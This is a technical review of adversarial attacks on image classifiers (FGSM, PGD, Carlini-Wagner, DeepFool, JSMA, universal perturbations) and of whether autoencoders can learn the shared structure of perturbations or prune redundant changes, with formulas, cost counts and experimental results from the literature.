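# Learning the Structure of Adversarial Perturbations with an Autoencoder

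## Adversarial examples, autoencoders and the cost of attacking one image at a time

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a machine-learning classifier mislabels it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). After they made barely visible changes to a set of unrelated photographs, AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled them all as ostriches.

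Most attacks of this kind run a new search for every image, without reusing earlier results. Since 2017, several groups have instead trained a neural network once, often an autoencoder, and reused it on images outside the training set. A learned attack should need less computation per image. Whether it works as well depends on which attack it is compared with, so this section describes the older attacks first.

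### What counts as an adversarial example

An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers and returns a probability for each possible label. Its answer is the label with the highest probability. Each number is an input feature, the value of one pixel in one colour channel, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. A greyscale handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset has 28 × 28 = 784 features. A colour picture from CIFAR-10 has 3,072, and Inception v3, a classifier for the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet dataset, takes 268,203. The target model is the classifier under attack, and the perturbation δ is the adversarial example x′ minus the original image x.

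An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, so it is easier than a targeted attack, which has to produce one particular wrong label, the target label. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2017) gives two usual ways to carry out an untargeted attack. One is to run a targeted attack for several wrong labels and keep the smallest perturbation, and the other is to reduce the probability of the correct label.

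Attackers also differ in how much of the target model they can see. With full ("white-box") access, they have the model's weights and can compute gradients. The loss measures how far the model's output is from a given label, and the gradient gives how fast the loss changes as each input feature increases slightly. One forward pass computes the output, and a backward pass then computes the derivatives for all the features at once. Without the weights, attackers can't compute gradients. Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, divide attacks without gradients into score-based ones, which use the labels and their confidence levels, and decision-based ones, which use only the label. Both query the model one input at a time.

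An attacker without access to the target model can also build the adversarial example on a surrogate model, a classifier whose weights they can inspect, and hope that it transfers. Szegedy and colleagues found that transfer varied widely among six small MNIST classifiers, with examples made for one causing error rates between 2% and 87.1% on the others.

### Three ways to measure a change

"Slightly" needs a number, and the literature uses three. L0 distance counts the changed features, L2 distance is the ordinary Euclidean length of the perturbation, and L-infinity distance is the largest single change. Take a grey image of four pixels:

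- original image: (0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4)
- adversarial example: (0.2, 0.8, 0.5, 0.4)
- perturbation: (0, +0.3, −0.4, 0)

Two features changed, so L0 = 2. The L2 distance is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, and the L-infinity distance is 0.4.

If the attacker resets the second pixel to 0.5 and the classifier still gives the wrong label, the change of +0.3 was a redundant perturbation. Undoing it cuts L0 to 1 and L2 to 0.4 but does not change L-infinity, so work on trimming adversarial examples reports L0 and L2.

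L0 is counted in two ways for colour images. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, count a pixel once even if all three of its channels change, while other authors count each changed channel separately. The same perturbation can therefore have an L0 three times as large in one paper as in another.

### Attacks that follow the sign of the gradient

The cheapest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. With J(x, y) for the loss at image x and correct label y, the rule is

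x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Every feature moves by the same amount ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. For a targeted attack, the plus sign becomes a minus and the target label t replaces y.

The rule comes from treating the loss as linear near x. If a score is a weighted sum of n features and the weights have average size m, moving each feature by ε in the direction of its weight raises the score by ε·m·n. The effect grows with n, while the L-infinity distance stays at ε. With m = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the score rises by 0.78 for an MNIST digit and by 268 for an Inception image. Real networks are not linear, but they were close enough to linear for the attack to work. At ε = 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues got a maxout network to misclassify 89.4% of the altered MNIST digits.

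The drawback is distortion. If all 784 features of a digit change by 0.25, the L2 distance is 0.25 × √784 = 7 and the L0 distance is 784, the maximum. Many of those changes may have no effect on the classification.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, repeat the step with a smaller size α:

x₀ = x, xₙ₊₁ = Clip(xₙ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(xₙ, y)))

The clipping keeps every feature within ε of its original value and inside the valid range. On the 0–255 scale, they set α = 1 and ran min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps, or 20 steps at ε = 16. They tested both forms against Inception v3 on 50,000 ImageNet images. FGSM halved the accuracy even at the smallest ε, but increasing ε reduced it almost no further until ε passed 32. The iterated attack, which targeted the label the classifier rated least likely, caused most images to be misclassified at small ε.

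*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) treats the iterated rule as projected gradient descent (PGD), replacing the clipping with a projection onto the permitted set of images. The name PGD usually also implies a random starting point near x, though Morimoto and colleagues note that people often treat the two methods as identical. Running the attack from several random starts makes it stronger but multiplies the computation required. PGD is still a standard test. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that success rates rose on vision transformers with three random starts per input.

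### Attacks that look for the smallest change

FGSM and PGD fix a budget ε and try to increase the model's loss as much as possible within it. The attacks below look for the smallest change that produces a wrong label.

Szegedy and colleagues wanted the smallest δ for which the classifier outputs the target label t. That condition is hard to optimise directly, so they moved it into the objective:

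minimise c · |δ| + loss(x + δ, t), with every feature of x + δ between 0 and 1

They solved this with box-constrained L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that can keep each feature within its limits. The constant c sets the balance between staying close to the original image and getting the wrong label. Its right value isn't known in advance, so the attack solves the whole problem again for each value it tries.

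Carlini and Wagner kept this structure and rebuilt the parts. Their L2 attack is

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max(max{Zᵢ(x′) : i ≠ t} − Zₜ(x′), −κ)

Z stands for the logits, the raw scores that the network turns into probabilities in its last step. With κ = 0, f is positive while any other label scores higher than t and falls to zero once t's score matches the highest of the others, so raising t's score further does not reduce f. A larger κ forces a more confident mistake. Replacing x + δ with ½(tanh(w) + 1) keeps the features between 0 and 1, and the optimiser searches over w.

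They tried seven candidates for f, and the distortion differed by a factor of three between the best and the worst. The worst was cross-entropy, the loss that earlier work had mostly used. In this attack, c multiplies the label term instead of the distance. The attack looks for the smallest c that still succeeds, using 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 optimisation steps each.

On their MNIST classifier, the average L2 distance was 1.76 for a random target label, 1.36 for the easiest and 2.60 for the hardest, so distances from attacks that choose target labels differently are not comparable. They also built an L0 version, which reruns the L2 attack, each time freezing the pixel whose change contributes least. Their L-infinity version penalises only the part of each change above a shrinking threshold.

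DeepFool gets small L2 perturbations with far less work. It is an untargeted attack, and Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, start from the case where the answer is exact. If a classifier has two labels and decides by the sign of f(x) = w·x + b, the nearest point with the other label lies straight across the boundary, at

δ = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖₂²

For a real network, DeepFool approximates each label's score with a linear function at the current image, moves the image to the nearest resulting boundary, and repeats until the label changes. It then lengthens the total perturbation by 2% to push the image across the boundary. Fewer than three steps were usually enough.

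The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), described by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, keeps L0 small. In each round, it computes the derivative of every output with respect to every input feature. A feature scores well if raising it increases the output for the target label and lowers the total for all the others, and its score is the product of the two effects. Few single pixels meet both conditions, so the attack scores pairs and sets the best pair to full intensity. It repeats the process until the network outputs the target label or the number of changed pixels reaches a limit. On MNIST, the attack succeeded 97.10% of the time and changed 4.02% of the features on average, about 32 pixels.

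JSMA scores pairs of pixels, which does not scale to large images. Carlini and Wagner estimated that an ImageNet image would take 2³⁶ operations per round, and they reported that JSMA failed on ImageNet. On MNIST, their own L0 attack needed to change 16 pixels on average, while JSMA needed to change 45 or 56 in their tests, depending on the variant.

### Counting passes

Running time depends on the hardware and the quality of the code, so forward and backward passes are a fairer measure of computation. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) reports the computation for its attack as two forward passes and one backward pass per iteration, multiplied by the number of iterations and the number of restarts. The counts below use the same method for one image and a classifier with ten labels, and leave out the final pass that confirms the label.

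| Attack | Distance | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | L-infinity | 1 | 1 |
| Iterated FGSM, ε = 16 | L-infinity | 20 | 20 |
| PGD, k steps, R starts | L-infinity | k × R | k × R |
| DeepFool, 2 steps | L2 | 2 | 20 |
| JSMA, 16 rounds | L0 | 16 | 160 |
| Box-constrained L-BFGS | L2 | at least 1 per iteration, for every c tried | the same |
| Carlini and Wagner, L2 | L2 | 200,000 | 200,000 |

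DeepFool and JSMA need derivatives for all ten labels, so ordinary backpropagation takes ten backward passes per round. Papernot and colleagues instead compute the derivatives for JSMA forwards, layer by layer. A tenth of the passes in the last row would usually be enough, because Carlini and Wagner found that 1,000 steps came within 5% of the optimum 92% of the time. They also ran hundreds of attacks in parallel on one graphics processor, and no attack took longer than a few minutes per image.

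An attack that makes more passes through the network does not always find a smaller perturbation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues timed three attacks on a CIFAR-10 network using a 2015 laptop. FGSM took 180 milliseconds per image, DeepFool 1.1 seconds and L-BFGS more than 50 seconds. Relative to the size of the image, the perturbations were 0.12 for FGSM, 0.023 for DeepFool and 0.024 for L-BFGS. Beating L-BFGS on speed is therefore not much of an achievement for a learned attack, since DeepFool did so in 2015 without any training.

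None of these methods reuses work from one image to the next, so attacking a thousand images does not reduce the computation needed for another. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack saves a good deal of time by starting each search from the solution to the previous one, but only within a single image.

### Autoencoders, and networks that only look like them

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress its input and then reconstruct it. The encoder turns an image into a short list of numbers, called the code, and the decoder turns the code back into an image of the original size. The layer that holds the code is called the bottleneck. Training reduces the reconstruction loss, typically the squared L2 distance between input and output, summed over the training images. For images, the encoder usually combines convolutions with down-sampling, and the decoder reverses this with up-sampling.

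The bottleneck makes the task worth learning because it prevents the network from simply copying its input. To reconstruct a 784-feature digit from, say, 32 numbers, the network has to exploit what digits have in common, such as strokes of similar width on an empty background. The same network would fail on random noise, because the pixels are unrelated to one another.

Papers on learned attacks use the word "autoencoder" more loosely. In *Method for Improving Quality of Adversarial Examples* (2022), Nguyen, Do Minh and colleagues train what they call an autoencoder, with an encoder and a decoder, but its output is a probability for each input feature and its training target is a list of zeros and ones. In *Adversarial Transformation Networks* (2017), Baluja and Fischer train one to produce an output that stays close to the input but changes the label that the target model gives. Both networks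 have the image-sized input and output of an autoencoder, but neither is trained to reconstruct its input faithfully.

A trained network can help an attacker in three ways:

- **Marking the features that need not change.** The network receives an existing adversarial example and estimates, feature by feature, which changes the attacker can undo. Some other attack has to come first, so the network adds to per-image optimisation instead of replacing it. This is the use that Nguyen and colleagues chose.
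- **Producing a complete adversarial image.** Here one forward pass through the trained network replaces the whole search. Baluja and Fischer compare this to artistic style transfer, where gradient descent on each picture gave way to a separately trained network. Once trained, their network needs no gradients from the target model, and it runs faster than FGSM if it is no larger than that model. The risk is a weaker attack or a larger perturbation than a dedicated search would have found; the average loss is the amortisation gap.
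- **Defining a smaller space to search.** The attacker still searches for each image, but adjusts the 32 numbers that go into a decoder and leaves the 784 features to follow. This is most attractive when gradients are unavailable and every trial costs a query. The catch is that the search can only find what the decoder is able to produce, and an adversarial example outside that range stays out of reach however long the search runs.

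## Whether perturbations for different images have a common structure

All three uses assume that the perturbation for a new image has something in common with those for the training images. Otherwise, training on a thousand attacks would not help with the next one. There is good evidence that perturbations do share something. It is less clear how much a network gains from using the individual image, and on MNIST the gain may be very small.

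### Removing perturbations with an autoencoder

In *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Gu and Rigazio (2014) looked for a defence. They attacked four MNIST classifiers with a simplified L-BFGS attack, which used one value of c for all the images, and got error rates of at least 99.6%. They then trained an autoencoder with layers of 784, 256, 128, 256 and 784 units to turn adversarial examples back into the clean digits and to return clean digits unchanged.

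They trained one such autoencoder on the attacks against each classifier and tested all four on newly attacked test digits. As a control, they trained another autoencoder only on digits with random Gaussian noise (standard deviation 0.1) added to every pixel. The table gives each classifier's error rate on adversarial examples after an autoencoder has cleaned them.

| Classifier under attack | Autoencoder trained on attacks on this classifier | Trained on attacks on another classifier | Trained on Gaussian noise only |
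|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 100 units per layer | 2.3% | 2.3–5.2% | 5.0% |
| Fully connected, 200 units per layer | 2.2% | 2.2–5.4% | 4.9% |
| Autoencoder-based | 2.7% | 3.5–9.2% | 11.5% |
| Convolutional | 2.6% | 7.6–8.3% | 9.1% |

Every autoencoder trained on attacks recovered at least 90% of the errors, even for classifiers whose attacks it had not been trained on. Gu and Rigazio concluded that adversarial noise has a simple structure that is easy to exploit.

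The control allows another explanation. An autoencoder can restore a digit by learning what perturbations look like and subtracting them, or by learning what clean digits look like and replacing any odd input with a plausible digit close to it. Gaussian noise has no pattern to learn, so the control autoencoder must have done the second, and it still recovered between 88% and 95% of the errors. On the two fully connected classifiers, it did slightly better than the autoencoder trained on attacks against the convolutional network.

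Knowledge of the perturbations therefore accounts for at most the remaining gap of 2.7 to 8.8 percentage points when the autoencoder trained on attacks against the same classifier. Much of that gap disappears when the attacks come from a different classifier. Some of the effect required no learning, since slightly blurring the images cut the error of the smaller fully connected network from 99.9% to 43.5%. Later defences have also done without attack data. In *Adversarial Defense based on Structure-to-Signal Autoencoders*, Folz, Palacio and colleagues (2018) trained their autoencoder on about 100 million ordinary photographs and then adjusted the decoder with gradients from the classifier.

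Gu and Rigazio also joined the autoencoder and the classifier into one network and attacked the combined network. It was easier to fool than the classifier alone. The average distortion the attack needed fell from 0.084 to 0.049 for the smaller fully connected network, and from 0.095 to 0.038 for the convolutional one. So the autoencoder had learned to remove the perturbations that one attack had found, but many others still worked, and some of them were smaller.

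The experiment also tests whether a network can remove perturbations, whereas a learned attack has to produce them. A network that can restore a perturbed digit may not be able to generate the perturbation.

### One perturbation for most images

A more direct test is to build a perturbation from some images and add it to others. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single perturbation v, no larger than a limit ξ, that changes the classifier's label for most images. Their algorithm starts with v = 0 and goes through a set of training images:

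1. Add v to the image. If the label changes, go on to the next image.
2. If it does not, run DeepFool from that point to find the smallest extra change that does alter the label, and add this change to v.
3. If v is now larger than ξ, project it back to the permitted size.

The algorithm passes over the set repeatedly until v changes the labels of a chosen share of the images.

A perturbation computed from 10,000 ImageNet training images, with an L-infinity limit of 10 on the 0–255 scale, changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of 50,000 unseen images, depending on which of six networks was attacked. These rates count any change of label, even if the original label was wrong. On GoogLeNet, a perturbation computed from only 500 images, fewer than one per ImageNet category, changed more than 30% of the labels.

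To explain this, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the smallest perturbation for each of many images on the network CaffeNet, scaled them all to the same length and made them the columns of a matrix. The singular values of such a matrix show how many directions are needed to describe its columns. The values decline slowly for unrelated random vectors, but they fell quickly for the perturbations, so a small number of directions largely described them. The researchers then added a random vector from the space spanned by the first 100 directions to images not used in the computation, which changed 38% of the labels. A random vector of the same length from the full space changed 10%, and the universal perturbation changed about 85%.

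This is much better evidence than the denoising experiment, because knowledge of clean images can't explain it. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) links the shared directions to the shape of the decision boundary, the surface where the classifier's label changes. Near many images, the boundary curves strongly in those directions but is nearly flat in random ones. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) computes universal perturbations from the derivatives of a network's hidden layers, again with relatively few images.

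Universal perturbations are not unique, which limits how much a learned attack can gain from their common structure. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled the training images and ran the algorithm again, they got perturbations nearly perpendicular to the earlier ones, with normalised inner products of at most 0.1. Predicting the perturbation another attack produced for an image is therefore harder than learning to fool the classifier, which requires finding only one direction that works, because the other attack could have succeeded in many different ways.

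The common structure also depends on how the target model was trained. Gupta, Sinha and colleagues (2019), in *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, repeated the singular-value analysis with FGSM perturbations on MNIST. A random vector from the first five directions changed an ordinary classifier's label 36% of the time. For a classifier trained on adversarial examples, it did so 1.7% of the time, and the singular values declined more slowly. They also fitted flat surfaces to the boundaries between pairs of digits. In the ordinary classifier, 38 of 81 boundaries were close to flat, compared with none in the adversarially trained one. A learned attack that does well on an undefended model may rely on a regularity that adversarial training removes.

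### Perturbations that predict the label

Shared directions show that perturbations resemble one another, but not why. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that perturbations contain real information about the label. By "feature" they mean any function f that turns an image into a number, for instance a measure of how furry it looks, rather than a single input value. For two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, they call a feature useful if it correlates with the label:

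E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robust if it stays useful after the worst permitted perturbation δ:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using any useful feature, including non-robust ones, which a tiny change to the image can reverse. On this view, an attack works by reversing non-robust features, and perturbations for different images are alike because they reverse the same ones.

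In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues picked a random target label for each CIFAR-10 training image, perturbed the image until a standard classifier assigned it that label, and saved the perturbed image with the target label. For example, a dog image that the classifier now labeled "cat" went into the new training set as a cat. To a person, almost all the labels in this set look wrong. They trained a new classifier on this set, and it scored 63.3% on ordinary images with correct labels, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for training on the original data.

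In a harder version, the true label determined the target label, so that every dog, for example, was labelled a cat. The visible content is then misleading, because a network that learns to recognise dogs will call them cats. The new classifier still reached 43.7% accuracy. On a version of ImageNet with fewer classes, accuracy was 87.9% in the easier version and 64.4% in the harder one. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both CIFAR-10 experiments in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

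In these training sets, little besides the perturbations connected the images to useful labels. So perturbations towards the same target label must share something that a network can learn and that also occurs in unaltered images of the target class. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether such features are really useful, but that doesn't matter for a learned attack as long as the target model relies on them. The experiments don't show what form the shared part takes. It could be nearly the same pattern of pixels every time, or it could depend on where the object is and what it looks like.

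Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that not all perturbations work this way. To estimate how many do, Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of the target model from different random starting weights. They measured how far each perturbation moved the copies' average output, relative to the typical difference between clean images of the two labels. A score near zero means that the perturbation hardly affects the copies and exploits a quirk of the target model.

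The share of successful PGD examples that scored below 0.1 fell as the budget ε grew, from 64.3% at ε = 1/255 to 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. At 8/255, nearly all the successful perturbations therefore used features that other copies of the model had also learned. Attacks such as DeepFool, which look for the smallest possible change, may exploit quirks of a single model more often, but Crawford and colleagues tested only PGD here.

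Quirks are probably also harder to learn. Crawford and colleagues made one set of adversarial examples designed not to affect the copies, then applied small random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes. The target model returned to the original label in 85.7% of cases, whereas ordinary PGD examples kept their target label 95.1% of the time. A perturbation that stops working when its image changes slightly is unlikely to carry over to other images.

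### Rank, frequency and the size of the shared space

Several papers from 2026 describe perturbations as low-rank. This can mean either that perturbations for many images lie in a small set of common directions, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found, or that the rows of a single perturbation, laid out as a grid of pixels, resemble one another. Only the first property helps an attack to generalise.

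Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, offer a proof that perturbations are low-rank. The proof uses the same linear approximation as DeepFool, in which the smallest perturbation points along the difference between the gradients of two labels' scores. For each image, the perturbation therefore lies in a space with at most as many dimensions as there are labels. But the gradients change from image to image, so the argument would hold even if the spaces for different images had no direction in common.

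They also measured rank within each image. They took 1,000 perturbations from the Carlini and Wagner attack and kept only the largest 20% of each one's singular values. The median L2 distance rose from 2.27 to 2.44, which they read as a sign of low rank. *DUNE* (2026), a study of perturbations that protect photographs from face-swapping software, found less clear evidence of low rank. For PGD perturbations of 500 faces, the median estimated rank was 11 for each 256 × 256 colour channel, but those 11 components held only about 28% of the energy (the sum of the squared changes).

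Liu and colleagues' evidence about common directions comes from their attack. They computed gradients for 9,000 ImageNet images on one network and trained an autoencoder to compress and reconstruct them. They then attacked a different network, which had been trained from scratch on photographs of birds and returned only labels. They used HopSkipJumpAttack, an existing decision-based attack that tries random changes to estimate which way to move. When the random changes came from the trained decoder, the median L2 distance fell from 1.81 to about 0.6. With an autoencoder trained on gradients for celebrity faces, it fell to about 0.76. So the autoencoder had learned something that carried over to other images, another model and a different subject.

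What the autoencoder learned is less certain. Principal component analysis, the standard linear method for finding common directions, hardly improved on the original attack, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the structure is non-linear. However, they kept 9,024 components, about as many as there were training images, so the subspace was not small. They also did not compare the autoencoder with random smooth patterns in their ablation, so some of the benefit could come from trying smoother changes.

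Perturbations don't clearly share a frequency range either. Gu and Rigazio inferred from their blurring test that adversarial noise is mostly high-frequency, or made of fine detail. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) tests this kind of claim directly on vision-language models, which answer questions about images. PGD succeeded 79.0% of the time when restricted to low frequencies and 82.3% when restricted to high ones. The search method also affects the frequencies. In *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), attacks that adjusted pixels directly produced diffuse, texture-like perturbations, while an attack that worked through an image decoder produced mostly low-frequency ones.

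Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured something larger: the whole set of inputs that a classifier assigns to one class with more than 90% confidence. They started from random noise, followed the gradient until the classifier was confident, and repeated this many times. From the variance λⱼ of the resulting images along each principal direction, they calculated an effective dimension:

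d = (Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²

The dimension was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for a standard CIFAR-10 network, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. The inputs that a classifier labels as a cat therefore extend in almost every direction.

This is compatible with a small shared subspace, because the two groups measured different things. Salvatore and colleagues sampled from everything the classifier accepts, starting from noise, while Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked only at the smallest perturbations around real images. A vast number of perturbations would fool the classifier, and each attack returns a narrow selection of them. A network trained on one attack's results therefore learns the regularities of that attack as well as the weaknesses of the target model.

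### ASP: one pattern for each pair of classes

If perturbations from one class to another are similar enough, an attacker can skip the neural network and store a pattern. Yu, Dong and Chen (2018), in *ASP*, did this with the saliency maps that JSMA uses. The attack has a fitting stage and a cheap attack stage:

1. For every training image and every wrong label, compute the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of each output with respect to each input feature. Turn it into a saliency map, scored as in JSMA except that raising a pixel has to lower the output for the true label and raise the total for the wrong ones.
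2. Collect all the maps for one pair of true and target class, and fit a single pattern to them by linear regression. Ten classes give 90 patterns.
3. To attack a new image, look up the pattern for its pair, rank the pixels by their score in the pattern, and raise the top-ranked ones by a fixed step.
4. If the classifier still gives the true label, raise the next ten pixels and check again. Repeat until the label changes or the list runs out.

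The attack stage needs no gradients. On MNIST, Yu and colleagues settled on changing 21.7% of the pixels, about 170 of 784. This reduced the classifier's accuracy to 1.4% before they added any further pixels. FGSM, iterated FGSM and DeepFool each changed between 64% and 72% of the pixels.

They timed the attacks on 1,000 images with one graphics card, setting the parameters so that each attack caused slightly more than 90% misclassification on MNIST and 85% on CIFAR-10.

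| Attack | MNIST, seconds per 1,000 images | CIFAR-10, seconds per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| ASP | 0.44 | 2.1 |
| FGSM | 0.94 | 3.4 |
| Iterated FGSM | 7.65 | 25.1 |
| DeepFool | 44.3 | 26.9 |

ASP is about twice as fast as FGSM on MNIST and 1.6 times as fast on CIFAR-10, which is roughly what one would expect from leaving out the backward pass. The hundredfold speed-up is only relative to DeepFool on MNIST, and DeepFool solves a different problem because it looks for the smallest change. The times also leave out the fitting stage, which needs a Jacobian for every training image. Yu and colleagues do not report how long fitting took.

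The success rates also need careful interpretation. Each pattern has a target label, but the attack stops at any wrong label, so these are untargeted results. Yu and colleagues define success as one minus the classifier's accuracy. Their CIFAR-10 classifier was 85% accurate, so the success rate would be 15% with no attack. ASP reached 85% success on CIFAR-10 by changing 20% to 30% of the input with a step of 0.2, more than six times the 8/255 budget in the PGD experiments above.

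They also report that ASP scores best on a new efficiency measure, which gives higher scores to attacks that change pixels with high saliency. ASP chooses pixels by their predicted saliency, so it is almost guaranteed to score well.

The more informative comparison is with JSMA, which starts from the same kind of map but recomputes it for each image after every change. On its own MNIST classifier, JSMA changed about 32 pixels to reach a chosen target label, while ASP changed about 170 for the easier untargeted task. The classifiers and step sizes differed, so the ratio is only a rough guide. Still, using a stored pattern seems to be faster but to change many pixels that the particular image did not require.

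### The fixed pattern as a control

For a given pair of classes, ASP ranks the pixels in the same order for every image. It does not use the slant of a digit or the thickness of its strokes, yet it fooled an MNIST classifier on almost every digit. A neural network with a similar success rate on unseen digits may therefore have learned only a fixed ranking for each class pair. That success rate would show that the attack generalises, but the network would have to outperform the best fixed pattern to show that it responds to the individual image.

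Gupta and colleagues ran something close to this comparison. Their baseline is a one-step attack that treats the classifier as linear around each image and moves the image towards the nearest other label. They first simplified it by replacing the nearest label with the average of all the other labels. They then made the perturbation independent of the image by removing the network's activation functions and computing one perturbation for each true class from the weights alone. The table gives the share of images on which each version fooled the classifier.

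| Dataset and L-infinity limit | Computed for each image, nearest label | Computed for each image, average of other labels | Fixed for each true class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.5% | 81.5% | 87.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 97.5% | 83.9% | 51.8% |
| ImageNet (VGG-16), 10/255 | 99.4% | 96.2% | 46.0% |

On MNIST, the fixed perturbation did better than the version that used the image and the same average target. It lost 32 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 50 on ImageNet. This makes sense because MNIST digits are all centered and about the same size, while a dog can be anywhere in a photograph.

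However, the losses on natural images overstate the benefit of using the image. Removing the activation functions also makes the approximation of the network cruder, and the fixed pattern had not been optimised on data. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' universal perturbation for VGG-16, with the same limit of 10/255, fooled 78.3% of images without using the class. Compared with that, using the image adds about 21 points rather than 50.

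A fair control therefore fits its pattern on the same training images as the learned attack, and both attack the same classifier under the same distance limit. The control should also use the same label information. If the network trains on one class pair at a time, as in the redundancy experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, the control should have one pattern for each pair. For a network that marks which changes to undo, the control is a fixed list of input features whose changes are undone in every image of the pair.

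The control matters in practice because some of Baluja and Fischer's transformation networks produced nearly identical perturbations for different inputs. Researchers can check for this without fitting a pattern: they can add the perturbation a network made for one image to another image of the same class. If it works just as well on the second image, the network has learned a pattern for the class.

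## Finding the changes an attack did not need

A network that learns to mark redundant perturbations needs training examples where they are already marked. Repeated tests on the target model can find these perturbations without any training. These tests are also the baseline that the trained network has to outperform.

Nguyen and colleagues start from three definitions, for an original image x, an adversarial example x′ and a target model M:

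- An adversarial feature is an input feature that the attack changed, so x′ᵢ ≠ xᵢ.
- The perturbation β of an adversarial feature is redundant if M gives x′ and x′ − β the same label.
- An improved adversarial example is the result of removing redundant perturbations from x′, provided that M still gives it the same label as x′.

The second definition applies to one feature at a time, while the third applies to all the removals together. Most of the difficulty comes from this difference.

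### Why FGSM and L-BFGS change too much

FGSM changes pixels with almost no influence as much as it changes the most influential ones. The attacker also fixes the size of this change, ε, in advance, so a digit that would have crossed the decision boundary at ε = 0.1 is still perturbed at ε = 0.25.

L-BFGS takes distance into account but still makes redundant changes. Nguyen and colleagues attribute these to local minima, because the network is non-linear and the optimiser can settle on a perturbation that is not the smallest. The constant c probably matters too. If it gives the distance too little weight, the search ends well past the boundary.

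The squared L2 penalty is also very small for tiny changes. A change of 0.001 to a pixel adds a millionth to the squared distance, so the penalty does little to keep any pixel exactly unchanged. For a linear classifier, the smallest L2 perturbation is proportional to the weights and alters every feature whose weight is not zero.

A change can be tiny without being redundant. The shortest L2 perturbation ends right at the decision boundary, so undoing any helpful change, however small, restores the original label. A perturbation can therefore change all 784 features of a digit without any of those changes being redundant. Pruning can undo changes only to the extent that the attack went past the boundary.

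### The greedy algorithm

The algorithm takes the adversarial example, the original image, the target model and a block size α. It works as follows:

1. Ask the model for the label of the adversarial example.
2. List the changed features, from the top left corner of the image to the bottom right.
3. Cut the list into consecutive blocks of α features.
4. Restore all the features in one block to their original values and ask the model for the label again.
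5. If the label has changed, undo the restoration. Otherwise keep it. Then go on to the next block and do the same.
6. After the last block, halve α, rounding down, and return to step 2 with the features that still differ. Stop when α reaches zero.

Large blocks come first because one call to the model can then clear many features. Small blocks pick up what the large ones missed. Nguyen and colleagues start with α = 6 on MNIST, which gives passes with blocks of 6, 3 and 1. On CIFAR-10 they start with 60, which gives 60, 30, 15, 7, 3 and 1. (Their prose, unlike their listing, stops the algorithm before the pass with single features.)

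Each block costs one forward pass. If nₖ features still differ at the start of pass k, the total is

calls = 1 + Σₖ ⌈nₖ / αₖ⌉

If every restoration fails, which is the worst case, a digit with all 784 features changed takes 1 + 131 + 262 + 784 = 1,178 calls. If the first pass restores 82% of the features and the later ones restore nothing, the total is about 316. The worst case for a CIFAR-10 image is 4,896 calls. Removing the unneeded changes from an FGSM attack can therefore take hundreds of times more computation than the attack itself. The algorithm doesn't need gradients, though, and it would also work on a target model whose internals are hidden, using one query per block.

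Nguyen and colleagues ran the procedure on 1,000 adversarial examples from each of three attacks. Each thousand took 80 to 120 seconds on MNIST and 251 to 261 seconds on CIFAR-10. They wanted to replace most of these calls with a single pass through a trained autoencoder.

### Redundancy depends on the other changes

Suppose an attack has changed ten pixels. The margin is the target label's score minus the highest score of any other label, and it happens to be

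margin = −2 + 0.3 × (number of changed pixels)

The classifier gives the target label as long as the margin is above zero. With all ten changes, the margin is +1.0. Undoing any one change lowers the margin to +0.7, so each of the ten is redundant by the definition above. Undoing three lowers it to +0.1, and undoing a fourth lowers it to −0.2, so the attack fails.

So the attacker can undo any three of the changes. There are 120 ways to choose them, and each leaves a different set of seven changes, none of which can also be undone. Every changed pixel is in 84 of these sets and missing from the other 36, so whether a pixel is needed depends on which other changes remain.

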